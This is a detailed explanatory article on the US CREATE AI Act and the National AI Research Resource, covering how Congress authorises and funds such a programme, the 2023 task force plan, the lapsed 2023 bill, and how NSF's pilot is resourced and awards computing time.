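# The CREATE AI Act: a US bill to give researchers shared computing for AI

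## What the bill would create, and how Congress makes and funds a programme

The CREATE AI Act (Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence) is a bill in the US Congress that would establish by law the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data, software, models and training for researchers. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted 29-0 to advance it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Six days later, in the Fortune article *One rare bipartisan AI bill is moving through Congress*, Björkman and Brewer (2026) urged lawmakers to pass it. Both work in government affairs at Cognizant, a technology services company. By early December the full House had not voted on the bill, and the Congress considering it ends in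 early January 2027.

### What the NAIRR is and who could use it

Through the NAIRR, federal agencies, states, universities and companies contribute computer time, datasets, software and AI models, which researchers apply to use. A pilot has run since January 2024. The House Science Committee voted on its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) (the "House substitute"). The substitute lists computing, data, software, models, educational materials and "testbeds", or controlled settings for trying out AI systems. The U.S. Senate's separate bill, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), has nearly the same list.

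Both texts put the National Science Foundation (NSF) in charge. NSF is the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research outside medicine. It mostly pays others to do the work, and says in *Super Intelligence*, its web page on AI research, that it fulfils its mission by funding proposals from scientists, engineers and educators. Similarly, NSF would oversee the NAIRR and set its policies, but could have an outside organisation, which the House substitute calls the Operating Entity, run it day to day.

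To use the NAIRR, a researcher, teacher or student would have to be in the United States and belong to an eligible institution. Under the House substitute, these are universities, nonprofits, federal agencies, federally funded research centres and small businesses that have received federal money. Groups of these institutions could apply together. Staff of the agencies and research centres could also get access if their work required it. Large technology companies and hobbyists with no institution are not on the list, but NSF and the White House science office could add categories.

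Applicants would mostly ask for compute, the processing power needed to train, run or study an AI model. Researchers usually measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) describes a project that lacks compute: several hospitals want to study a rare complication, but each sees too few cases alone, and the university team that could lead the research has no computer big enough. In an invented example, a team that needs 64 chips for ten days would use 15,360 GPU-hours, which would cost about $46,000 for a single attempt at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Under the CREATE AI Act, the lead researcher would instead apply to the NAIRR, describe the study and ask for the hours. If the application succeeded, the team might run its job on a computer that another university or a cloud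 company had lent to the pool. NSF could charge fees, but both texts would then require it to keep a free tier, so a request of this size might cost the team nothing. An award of computer time would not give anyone the right to move the hospitals' patient data.

AI research needs so much compute because training a model means passing enormous quantities of data through it repeatedly, each time adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Large companies can buy the chips and collect the data in the course of business, but a university department that relies on grants usually can do neither. Klosowski cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models it tracked for 2025. That figure is better evidence of who builds the most prominent models than of what universities lack, since much academic work, such as testing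 a finished model, takes far less compute than building one. Roll Call reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill, said at the June meeting that as the computing requirements grow, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

### The steps from bill to law

A member of either chamber starts the process by introducing a bill, which receives a number and goes to the committee that handles its subject. Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 2385, on 26 March 2025, and it went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the same day. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database that tracks legislation, lists no further action until June 2026, fifteen months later. Such gaps are common. The Congressional Research Service, in *Introduction to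 the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), cautions that many bills do not follow the textbook sequence.

Since both chambers have to pass a bill, its supporters often introduce a version in each. These companion bills have separate numbers, go through separate committees, and can differ in text. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Senate companion, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

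A committee that wants to move a bill holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose changes, some of them tiny, and vote on them. The House substitute directed NSF to encourage making the software and other resources built to administer the NAIRR open source, meaning that anyone may inspect and reuse them. In June Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, offered the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which added fewer than twenty words. It extended the clause to resources that others contribute to the NAIRR and called for resources that work across different platforms. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* shows that the committee agreed to the amendment by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records names.

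Another kind of amendment, an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", strikes out the whole bill after its opening formula and inserts a new text. Obernolte offered one for his own bill, and the committee adopted it, also by voice vote. The bill keeps its number and sponsors, so anyone who looks it up can mistake the old text for the current one. In early September 2026, LegiScan still offered the March 2025 version as the latest text of H.R. 2385.

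After amending a bill, the committee votes on whether to order it reported, which means sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation. The 29-0 vote ordered this bill reported, but the majority party's leaders decide what comes to the House floor, and even a unanimous committee cannot force them to bring a bill up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that the House then left Washington until after the November elections.

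On the floor, the House can pass a bill by simple majority, or by two-thirds under a faster procedure that it reserves for bills with little opposition. The Senate moves quickly only when no senator objects. If one does, ending debate generally takes 60 of 100 votes and days of floor time that leaders may prefer to use for other business.

The two chambers must then agree on identical text, either by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to negotiate a single version. This would take some work for the CREATE AI Act, because the House substitute and the Senate bill differ in substance. The agreed text goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this rarely happens. If the president does not act in that time, the bill becomes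 law unless Congress has adjourned, in which case it dies. A bill that reaches the president in the last days of a Congress therefore needs the president's signature.

A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapses. Its sponsors can introduce it again in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning, even if committees had already approved it. The first CREATE AI Act, the 2023 bill, lapsed this way. In September 2024, a coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, asked House leaders to pass that bill by itself or include it in "any must-pass legislation", meaning bills that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defence bill. Many small measures become law as part of such bills. In November, Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024), from a Stanford University institute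 that had helped to develop the idea of the NAIRR, argued that Congress had to act at once. Congress neither passed the bill by itself nor included it in a must-pass bill.

### Authorisation and appropriation

Congress normally creates programmes and funds them in separate laws, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. An authorisation creates a programme or permits spending on it, and an appropriation supplies the money, usually for one year at a time. The CREATE AI Act is an authorisation, so signing it into law would not in itself pay for any chips.

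The word "authorisation" has two meanings. A statute may create a programme and state its purpose. It may also authorise appropriations, which is in effect an invitation to Congress to provide funds later. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* explains that an authorisation of appropriations can name a sum or use the formula "such sums as are necessary". Neither wording provides any money. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, classes an authorisation of appropriations as guidance for later decisions.

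A law could create a programme to lend telescopes to schools and authorise $50 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, or $150 million in total. The legislators who write the science budget have to keep to a ceiling, and each year they could decide that other things matter more and give the programme nothing. The law would still be in force, and nobody would have broken it. The agency might even have appointed someone to run the programme, paid from its general staff budget, but the programme would have received none of the $150 million and no school would have a telescope.

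Congress can also fund a programme that has no current authorisation. For 2022, the Congressional Budget Office counted $461 billion in appropriations for purposes whose authorisations had expired. House and Senate rules distinguish between authorised and unauthorised appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *Authorization of Appropriations*, but Congress often waives them.

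Congress can appropriate money for an office that no statute establishes. It appropriated up to $10 million for 2026 for one such office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models and works on standards for them. Another bill from the June markup, sponsored by Obernolte, would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that he called this sum insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Members will bargain over an authorised figure because it gives budget-writers a starting point.

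Neither the House substitute nor the Senate bill for the CREATE AI Act authorises a specific sum, or even "such sums as are necessary". Each would create the programme and leave its size to later budgets. NSF could pay for the NAIRR from its general research funds, and the House substitute would let other federal agencies contribute equipment or money. Both texts would let NSF keep any fees it charged users, but fees are a poor source of funding for a programme whose users come to it because they cannot afford market prices. The programme would therefore depend on appropriations. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and one of the Senate sponsors, put $30 million for the NAIRR into an appropriations bill for the 2025 budget year, according to his office in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*. He did not need the CREATE AI Act to do that, and passing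 it would not oblige anyone to do so again.

### What codifying the NAIRR would change

Codifying a programme means writing into statute something that already exists by executive decision. The pilot grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order, but the pilot continued, according to the engineering society ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for the NAIRR, which two university supercomputing centres will lead, and began to make the pilot a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF did this without the CREATE AI Act in force, although FedScoop had reported when the House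 bill appeared in spring 2025 that the pilot's work needed an authorising law to continue. The case for codifying the programme therefore has to rest on something other than keeping it running.

A statute can require an agency to do what it now does by choice. At present NSF runs the NAIRR because it wants to, or because the White House wants it to. The Senate bill would require NSF's director to establish the NAIRR within one year of the bill becoming law. The House substitute would require the director to establish it only if he or she determines that the pilot has been successful. The text sets no test for success and no deadline for deciding, so a director who disliked the programme could judge the pilot unsuccessful or never make a decision. Much in such laws depends on whether a sentence uses "shall", which creates an obligation, or "may", which only gives permission. Under the House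 substitute the director "may" appoint an Operating Entity, and so could decline to.

A statute is also harder to undo than an executive decision. The Trump administration could rename the Biden-era AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and change its emphasis, without asking Congress. If the law required a NAIRR, a president who wanted to abolish it would need Congress to repeal that law. This protects the programme's existence more than its scale, since NSF could comply with a small website and a few donated machines. Neither version of the CREATE AI Act would stop NSF from cancelling individual grants, as it did from April 2025. It cancelled a large number that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had judged too focused on diversity. Government Executive reports that some of them dealt with detecting deepfakes.

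The bill would affect funding indirectly. A programme with its own statute is easier to defend in budget negotiations than one an agency started on its own, because supporters can point out that Congress has already decided it should exist. The Senate bill would also set up an office inside NSF whose duties include drawing up a budget for the NAIRR, though appropriators could still cut that budget to zero.

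## The task force plan of January 2023 and the first bill, 2023 to 2024

The idea behind the NAIRR came from universities. In 2020 the co-directors of Stanford HAI, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, called for a "national research cloud" to give academics affordable computing and access to government data. Leaders of other universities supported them. In the annual defence bill for 2021, Congress acted on a recommendation from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it had set up to study AI and defence, according to Senator Heinrich's office, but it ordered only a study.

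### The study that Congress ordered

The order is in section 5106 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that defence bill. It required NSF, in consultation with the White House science office, to set up a task force to determine whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable and to propose a roadmap for one. The roadmap had to cover nine subjects, including which agency should run the NAIRR, what security and civil rights protections it needed, how federal money and private partners could sustain it, and what kept researchers from using government data.

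The task force started work in June 2021 with twelve members, drawn equally from government, academia and private organisations. They included Li, heads of university supercomputing centres, and Andrew Moore, who managed AI at Google Cloud, a likely supplier. The task force held eleven public meetings and received 84 responses to its first request for comments, from companies such as Amazon Web Services and Nvidia and from critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute. A two-hour public listening session in June 2022 drew only eight speakers and finished after about 55 minutes.

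The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), concluded that a NAIRR was feasible and advisable. Most of the task force's members came from institutions that could expect to use, supply or oversee it, so their conclusion alone is weak evidence that the country needed one. In the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), dated 24 January, the deputy chief technology officer Alexander Macgillivray welcomed "a path to help create a more equitable future" for AI research.

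Equity was central to the task force's argument. It held that large companies, rich universities and national laboratories controlled most of the computing and data, which drew talent out of academia and narrowed the range of people and ideas in the field. It set four goals for the NAIRR: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve research capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It reported that Black students earned about 2 percent of the AI doctorates awarded to US residents in 2020, while Black people made up 13.6 percent of the population. That gap opens long before researchers apply for computing time, so cheaper computing could close only part of it.

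### Who would run it

The task force decided against handing everything to one agency, although that would have been the simplest arrangement, because an agency tends to serve its own mission and researchers with funding from elsewhere would lose out. Instead, it modeled its plan on how synchrotrons are run. A synchrotron is a machine that produces intense X-rays for many kinds of experiment. One agency acts as steward of the core facility, while other agencies, companies and institutions help to pay for the experimental stations around it.

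A majority of the members chose NSF as the steward. NSF would house a Program Management Office with eight to ten federal staff. A Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy, approve the operating plan and help choose suppliers. The head of the White House's National AI Initiative Office would lead the committee.

The Operating Entity, a non-governmental organisation or group of organisations under contract, would do the daily work. It would build the website where researchers applied, write the rules for users and make the computers work together, but it would not own most of the machines, which universities, national laboratories and companies would supply as "resource providers". Four boards would advise it on science, technology, ethics and the needs of users, and an outside evaluator would report on its performance every year. The task force had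 also proposed a board of directors in its interim report of May 2022, but dropped the idea because a board and a Steering Committee might give the Operating Entity conflicting instructions.

Under the plan, Congress would fund NSF to pay for the Operating Entity, and would separately fund each participating agency to pay for computers, data and other resources. This would give every agency a reason to care about the NAIRR. It would also make the NAIRR depend on several budget negotiations a year, since different subcommittees in Congress write the budgets of, for example, NSF and the Department of Energy. If one agency lost its share, the plan gave NSF no reserve to replace it.

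### What researchers would get, and how they would apply

The NAIRR Task Force mainly wanted to offer researchers computing, through a mix of university machines, government machines and commercial cloud services. The mix would include at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, which the task force used as its benchmark for a large project, has 175 billion.

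The plan measures capacity in hours on a machine with four GPUs, so each hour equals four GPU-hours. At opening, the NAIRR would offer 48 to 60 million such hours a year, enough to give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, it could give roughly half the hours to 25,000 people, at 1,000 hours each, and the rest to up to 40 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3. Full capacity would be three times as large. By simple division, the opening target would keep about 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs busy day and night, and the full target 64,000 to 82,000.

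Datasets for training AI can be many terabytes in size and take hours to move over the internet, so the task force wanted to store the important ones beside the computers. Researchers would also share and clean up data, code and models in a "data commons", and a public catalogue would list datasets along with their known faults. Federal agencies hold some of the most valuable data, on health, transport and natural hazards, but often restrict access to it. The NAIRR would send applicants for restricted data through the agencies' existing approval procedures. It would also collect and index teaching materials written by others.

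A researcher could get computing time in two ways. A federal agency could attach NAIRR credits to a research grant, so the researcher would not have to compete separately for computing time. Anyone else would apply to the Operating Entity. A small request, worth about $1,000 and suitable for a one-semester class, would need only a short form, and staff would answer within two weeks. For larger requests, a panel of experts would meet every quarter to review full proposals, and could grant a request, refuse it, reduce it or direct the applicant to a different machine. The hospital study described earlier, at 15,360 GPU-hours, would have gone to such a panel.

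The Operating Entity's leaders could hand out another 5 to 10 percent of the resources at their discretion, mainly for emergencies such as a pandemic. If capacity was left over, researchers could buy more than their free allowance, and people who did not qualify for free access could buy some too.

### Safeguards

The task force divided the NAIRR into an open zone for ordinary research and classrooms, and a secure zone for legally protected data, such as hospital patient records. The secure zone would probably open later, because legal agreements for sensitive data take longer to settle.

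The rules for protecting data follow the Five Safes, a framework statistical agencies use when they let outsiders work on confidential records. Each project needs approval, its members sign agreements and take training, they work in a controlled setting, the data is protected against identification of individuals, and results are checked before they leave that setting. All NAIRR users would have to take annual training on privacy and civil rights. The ethics board would help write criteria for judging proposals. The Operating Entity would quarantine datasets with legal or ethical problems and keep an archive of withdrawn ones so that researchers could study how biased data affects a model. A public register would list every project, its team, its data and its methods.

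Most of these measures protect the people whose data researchers use, or defend the system against intruders. The plan does less to address the risk that a user might build a dangerous model, even though the task force wanted a computer that could train very large models. The plan's draft legislation calls for reviews and audits covering safety, privacy and ethics, but gives no criteria for deciding which work is unsafe.

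### The phases and the budget

The plan had four phases. In the first year Congress would authorise and fund the NAIRR, and NSF would choose the Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would then build the website and bring in the first suppliers, so that research could begin no later than 21 months after launch. In the third phase the first group of suppliers would come into full use, and by the fourth year the NAIRR would be in steady operation.

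The task force also proposed a pilot on existing computers so that researchers would not have to wait for the full system. The pilot would wind down once that system was running. NSF launched its pilot before Congress had taken the first step in the main plan.

The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The annual figures in its budget actually add up to $2.65 billion:

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Six-year total |
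|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating Entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

About 85 percent would go to the resource providers. Because AI hardware becomes outdated quickly, the agencies would spend $750 million every two years on a new group of at least six providers, each serving for six years. Once the system had matured, about a third of it would be replaced every two years. The largest award would be $200 million, with $90 million to buy a computer and $110 million to run it. That split reflects a rule of thumb that a year of operation costs up to 20 percent of the purchase price, so running a computer for six years can cost more than buying it.

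The task force based these totals on one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. It raised that figure because researchers had asked for more time than the machines could provide. Meeting that demand would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per 1,000 users. The task force then allowed for rapid growth in AI research.

The budget looks small for the capacity it had to buy. At $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people over six years, while the full capacity target was for 150,000. Spread over the full 140 to 180 million hours, $375 million a year comes to between 52 and 67 cents per GPU-hour, even if nothing is spent on data and training, compared with the $3 assumed in the hospital study example. The target was not necessarily out of reach, because a publicly owned machine can be much cheaper than a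 rented one, chips improve, and many of the 150,000 would be students with light needs. But the figures are in 2022 dollars and are not adjusted for inflation or changes in GPU prices, so they are a fair guide to the scale of the spending but a much less reliable guide to how many people it would serve.

### What the 2023 bill kept, dropped and added

The task force attached a draft bill to its report. The bill would have authorised $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028, which adds up to almost exactly the plan's six-year budget. For comparison, Heinrich's office put NSF's total funding for AI research in 2023 at $700 million, although under the plan much of the new money would have gone to other agencies.

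Six months later, on 27 July 2023, Heinrich introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 2714 with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 5077 the next day. The Senate bill's sponsors were evenly split between the parties, but the House bill eventually had 57 Democratic sponsors and 12 Republican ones, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, even though Republicans held the House majority.

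The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023), in a version dated nine days before its introduction, follows the task force's draft closely, in places almost word for word. NSF would have had one year to establish the NAIRR. The bill kept the programme office, the interagency steering body, the competition to choose an Operating Entity, the outside evaluation and the free tier. It also kept the four kinds of resource: computing, data, educational tools and testbeds.

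The bill cut back or dropped much of the task force's detail. The task force wanted eight to ten people in the programme office, but the bill required at least three. The bill replaced the four advisory boards with committees and did not fix their number or subjects. It left out the large supercomputer, the public register of projects and the policies on electronic waste. The task force's draft required the Operating Entity to ensure diversity, equity and inclusion in all aspects of the NAIRR. The bill asked more modestly for better access, outreach and programmes for groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering.

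Some of the additions dealt with national security. The bill barred anyone who worked for or acted on behalf of the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and made one of the Operating Entity's leaders responsible for research security. The bill also made testing and evaluating AI systems a purpose of the NAIRR, and called for an interface that would let researchers query AI models.

The most important addition for AI safety was a reserved share of computing, which the task force's draft had not included. A "significant percentage" of each year's computing had to go to projects focused mainly on subjects such as privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security and the trustworthiness of AI. These projects would also get priority when applicants asked for more time than the NAIRR had.

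This duty was binding, since the text said "shall", but loosely defined. The bill set no number, so an administrator could have argued that 5 percent was significant. The list of subjects also ended with any other topic that showed a project to be in the public interest. A study of a rare surgical complication could have qualified on that ground, so the NAIRR might have met the requirement without supporting any research into whether AI systems are safe.

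The bill authorised no money. It left out the $440 million a year and put no other sum or formula in its place, so budget-writers would have had no figure to start from. It also made the list of resources "subject to the availability of appropriations".

*CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a paper from the centre-right American Action Forum, urged Congress to consider the effects of overlapping responsibilities for funding and oversight, and of possible diversity requirements. Responsibilities in the bill do overlap. The steering body would define the measures of performance, the programme office would set the criteria for evaluation, and the Operating Entity would recommend performance measures for a system that it ran itself. Both the steering body and the programme office would develop funding opportunities for resources. Agencies can share work like this, but when a programme disappoints, it is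 hard to tell which of them was responsible.

### Two committee approvals and no floor vote

The Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 2714 with a substitute text on 31 July 2024, according to GovInfo, the government's publishing site. On 11 September, the House Science Committee amended H.R. 5077 and agreed by voice vote to send it to the full House. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among the bill's endorsers, along with the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety legislation. Google and IBM sell cloud computing, which the NAIRR would buy.

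The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a committee approves it. Its *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), dated 18 December, covers ten House Science Committee bills, including six from the September meeting, but not H.R. 5077. The office expected none of the six to change direct spending, which needs no annual appropriation. For five of them, it did not estimate the cost of later appropriations, even though one of the five specified $10 million for an AI centre. An estimate for H.R. 5077, which specified no sum, would probably have been just as uninformative. The closest available figure is the task force's $2.6 billion estimate, which is for its plan rather than the bill.

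Neither bill got much further. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, did not formally report S. 2714 until 17 December, four and a half months after the committee had approved it. The bill went on the Senate calendar that day, and the record shows no later action. In the House, the last entry for H.R. 5077 is the committee's vote in September, so the committee never formally reported the bill, which would have put it on the House calendar. BillTrack50's *US HR5077*, a legislative database entry, marks the bill dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended.

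The Congress ended before either chamber voted on the bill, and the record does not show why leaders did not hold a vote. In the Senate, lack of time may be a sufficient explanation, because the bill became available for a vote only 17 days before the Congress ended, over Christmas, and a single objection could have used up the remaining time. That does not explain the delay in the preceding months, or the lack of a vote in the House.

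Other explanations are guesses. Republican leaders in the House may have seen little reason to give floor time to a bill with so few Republican sponsors, though the committee that approved it also had a Republican majority. Some members may have disliked the language on underrepresented groups. Cost may also have counted against it. Nextgov/FCW's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) reported that the next version, which Obernolte and Beyer introduced after Eshoo had retired, tried to "relieve the burden of funding" the NAIRR. This suggests that the sponsors saw money as an obstacle, but it does not show that money stopped the bill in 2024.

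## The pilot programme since 2024

By the time the 2023 bill lapsed, NSF had been running a small version of the NAIRR for almost a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot based on the task force's recommendations, and NSF launched it on 24 January 2024. At first NSF and the Department of Energy invited applications only for projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2024 they gave 35 projects access.

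President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The pilot continued because the revocation removed the instruction to run it but did not forbid it, and NSF could still fund it under the general powers it has used to pay for research computing for decades. NSF did change its justification for the pilot. Its *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025), published that May, ties the pilot to two of Trump's own orders, one on American leadership in AI and one on AI education, and to the 2020 law that had commissioned the task force. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for 2026, cites the same two orders and promises continued support for the pilot.

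The White House endorsed the programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's section on open-source AI recommended working with technology companies to give researchers more access to private-sector computing, models, data and software through the pilot. It also recommended building a lean, lasting organisation to run the NAIRR. These recommendations did not include a new law or a specific amount of funding.

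NSF's stated goals for the NAIRR have also moved away from the task force's. The task force wanted to make AI talent more diverse, but NSF's current NAIRR web page lists a goal to "expand the AI workforce" instead. The goal of trustworthy AI has become AI "interpretability, security and trust". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

NSF planned for the pilot to last two years. It would have expired in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF kept it going while it chose an organisation to run a permanent version.

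### What agencies and companies contribute

NSF leads the pilot with 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. University supercomputing centres supply most of the machines, many of which NSF had already funded for general scientific use. The other agencies mostly contribute data and advice. NASA provides datasets and the National Institutes of Health opens some of its biomedical data, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises on testing AI systems. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, but *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) does not list Summit among the machines available in January 2026.

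Companies and nonprofits make in-kind contributions, which are gifts of goods or services in place of money. NSF lists these among others:

| Contributor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in software and staff time for linking health records privately |
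| Vocareum | $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud services for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards training a model for science |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects |
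| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change |

The pledges with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, of which NVIDIA and Microsoft account for $50 million. Cloud credits cost the companies that give them less than their face value, so the gifts are worth less than the total suggests, but they are still large for a programme of this kind.

Donors can also stop giving. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, told applicants that NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google's cloud were all "on pause". Dahan and colleagues still listed all three as paused four months later. The companies may have used up what they had pledged. Either way, an applicant in early 2026 could not request the resource that made up 40 percent of the gifts' stated value through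 the main route.

Donors also have some say over research topics. Anthropic's original gift was for climate work, so a researcher who wanted to test Claude for dangerous behaviour would not have qualified for it. OpenAI's credits cover safety research, but researchers who use them to examine OpenAI's models depend on OpenAI for access.

### How a researcher applies

The pilot has four entry routes. Most researchers use the main one, which is for research projects. Teachers can apply for classroom resources, and newcomers can ask for a small "start-up" award. Some companies offer "deep partnerships", in which their staff work closely with a chosen research team.

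To apply by the main route, the lead researcher of the hospital study described earlier would write a proposal of up to three pages. About one page would explain the scientific goal, and another would estimate the computing and storage the team needed. The rest would describe the team and the technical help it wanted. Because the study uses patient records, the proposal would also have to state which privacy rules apply. Microsoft's gift includes computing that meets the federal rules on health data, so the team might use that.

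Everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but most of the machines are open to people who are not US citizens. The team must publish its results openly. The pilot's website lists each award and its lead researcher.

At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They check whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, the method is feasible, and the team is experienced and ready to start. They also check that the team needs the pilot's resources and has made a reasonable estimate of how much it needs. A committee with a representative of every resource provider then matches successful proposals to machines, and may cut the amount or choose a different machine. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* page said in 2024 that if the chosen machine lacked the capacity for a good proposal, the committee would move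 the proposal to other machines that could meet its needs as far as possible.

Every provider sits on that committee, so companies can see proposals before the award. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from outside partners. This helps protect researchers who plan to look for faults in a company's product, but it means giving up that company's credits.

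The researcher gets a decision within three months and then needs one to three weeks to get set up. The hospital team could wait almost four months to run its first job. It would then have twelve months to finish, compared with six under the NAIRR Pilot's early calls. For a start-up award, an applicant fills in an online form, gets an answer within two weeks and has up to three months on one machine. The task force had planned to review large requests only once a quarter.

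The pilot's focus areas have changed since it began. A notice on Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* page lists an earlier set, in which "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" was a separate area alongside cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and the environment. By September 2025 the nearest equivalent covered AI methods that enable scientific discovery and better "interpretability, security and trust", with no mention of "safety". Safety research had been the only subject of the first call, but was now part of one area among six. A study of whether a model deceives its users would probably still fit under "trust", and the pilot may also accept projects outside its focus areas.

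### What an award amounts to

Awards vary too much in size for any one to be typical. By October 2024, David Baker, a University of Washington biochemist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in chemistry, had received 5,000 hours on Lonestar6, a machine in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Applicants usually request time on Lonestar6 in node-hours, where a node is one computer containing several chips. If Baker's hours were node-hours and each node had four GPUs, he received 20,000 GPU-hours, worth $60,000 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier.

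NVIDIA's awards are of a similar size or larger. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of an NVIDIA post, gives the minimum as four of NVIDIA's DGX computers for a month. With eight GPUs in each computer running continuously for 30 days, that is 23,040 GPU-hours.

Michael and Middelkoop, who train applicants, show how a team arrives at such a number. They reproduce a request that they rate as excellent, from a team that wanted to develop and test a large model. In earlier work the team had found that training the model once took about 500 hours on an A100, a type of NVIDIA chip from 2020. It planned 200 training runs:

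| Task | Training runs | GPU-hours | Hours on Intel chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the main model | 40 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Test it on other data | 40 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Try more efficient designs | 100 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Test how it scales | 20 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 200 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The team wanted to divide the work between GPUs at Purdue University and Intel's AI chips in San Diego. It did not say how, but the numbers are consistent with an even split. A hundred runs at 500 hours each come to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the other hundred would take 25,000 hours if an Intel chip needed half as long as an A100. At $3 an hour, the GPU runs alone would cost $150,000. Purdue's machine offers 64 A100s to the pilot, so this project would occupy all of them for more than 32 days.

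The same training material includes a weaker request as an example of what reviewers reject. The team asked for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6, or 72,000 GPU-hours, but the earlier experiments it cited as evidence had each used between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours. It did not say how many such experiments it would run, so nobody could derive the total from those figures. Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to show every step of the calculation.

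Some projects don't need their own chips. In another request, offered as an example of good practice, the managers of a public data service wanted to use OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer visitors' queries. They expected to use 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) of input a month, at $5 per million, and 75 million tokens of output, at $15 per million. They estimated the monthly cost at $1,335 and asked for $16,000 for the year. The correct monthly figure is $1,375.

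Classes need less computing time per person. In a sample request for a course with 150 students, each student uses a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, for a total of 3,000 GPU-hours.

### How much computing the pilot has

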